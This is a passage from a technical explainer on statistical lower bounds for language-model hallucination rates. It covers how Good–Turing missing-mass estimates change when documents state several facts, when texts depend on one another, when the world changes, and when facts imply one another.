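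Errors in the training text should raise a calibrated model's error rate, because the model would repeat common myths as well as generate unseen falsehoods. Das and Srivastava also argue, without proving it, that their conclusions would still hold or become stronger under more realistic assumptions. However, their result that hallucination requires innovation would fail, because a model that only repeats its training data would no longer be free of errors.

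### Several facts in one document

The theorem allows at most one fact per document, but the counting method extends to real documents, which often state many. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the number of facts that appear only once, divided by the number of documents, estimates how many new facts the next document will contain. If a million documents state ten facts each on average, and three million facts appear only once, the next document should contain about three new facts. Dividing by ten gives a missing mass of about 30% of the facts in fresh text.

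Ayed and colleagues assume that facts appear in a document independently of one another. This is false of an obituary that gives a person's birthday, home town and job together. Their limit on the estimate's typical error, about 0.0045 new facts per document in this example, depends on this assumption. Their formula for the average doesn't, because it adds up the facts one at a time.

No one has extended the rest of the theorem in the same way, and the direction of the effect is unclear. Kalai and Vempala write that assuming one fact per document only simplifies the notation, but their conclusion warns that having several facts in a document might make errors less likely, in which case their bounds would not apply. An obituary's date of death and stated age, for example, narrow the date of birth to about a year. But a longer document also has more chances for error. A model that gets 30%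 of its facts wrong, independently, writes a ten-fact document without any error only 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8% of the time.

### Texts that depend on one another

The Good–Turing estimate can fail badly when training texts are not independent. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyse sequences in which each item tends to repeat the previous one. Suppose each text repeats the previous text's fact with probability 0.9, and otherwise states one of 100,000 equally common facts at random. A thousand texts then contain about 100 different facts, so the missing mass is about 99.9%. A text's fact appears exactly once only if the fact changes both just before and just after that text, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1. The singleton rate, which is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, is therefore about 1%.

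In this case the true floor is far above the one implied by the count. Pananjady and colleagues prove that collecting more texts doesn't necessarily remove the discrepancy. They propose a correction that ignores a window of neighbouring texts when checking whether a fact appears elsewhere. With a window of 50 texts on each side, the estimate in this example rises to about 99%. The correction requires knowing the order in which the texts were collected.

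Dependence can also raise the singleton count, as when developers delete duplicates and so turn repeated facts into singletons. Whether it raises or lowers the count in a real collection of web text depends on how people assembled the collection. The missing mass remains a valid basis for the floor, because Kalai and Vempala state their main theorem in terms of it, and the theorem holds for any set of true training statements. They need independence only to estimate the missing mass from singletons.

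They also assume that the world doesn't change. If 10% of fresh text concerns events after the end of the training data, more data about the past won't cover that 10%, and a count of singletons in the training data doesn't include it. A model calibrated to the new text would therefore have a higher floor than the one estimated from the count. This follows from the definition of missing mass, provided that the new facts are as hard to guess as the old ones.

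### Facts that overlap

Some statements imply others. If Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, she has eaten at Salumeria. If the training data contains only the statement about Tuesday, the more general statement counts as unseen, but a model can generate it with no risk of error. This breaks regularity and should lower the floor. Kalai and Vempala list overlapping facts as a limitation but prove nothing about the size of the effect.

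A natural fix is to count a fact as seen if the training data imply it, and Uzunoglu and colleagues do this for statements whose truth the data already settle. A text about Tuesday's lunch then states several facts at once, so the count must use the method for documents with several facts. Someone must also work out what each text implies, which is harder than recognising the same fact in different words.
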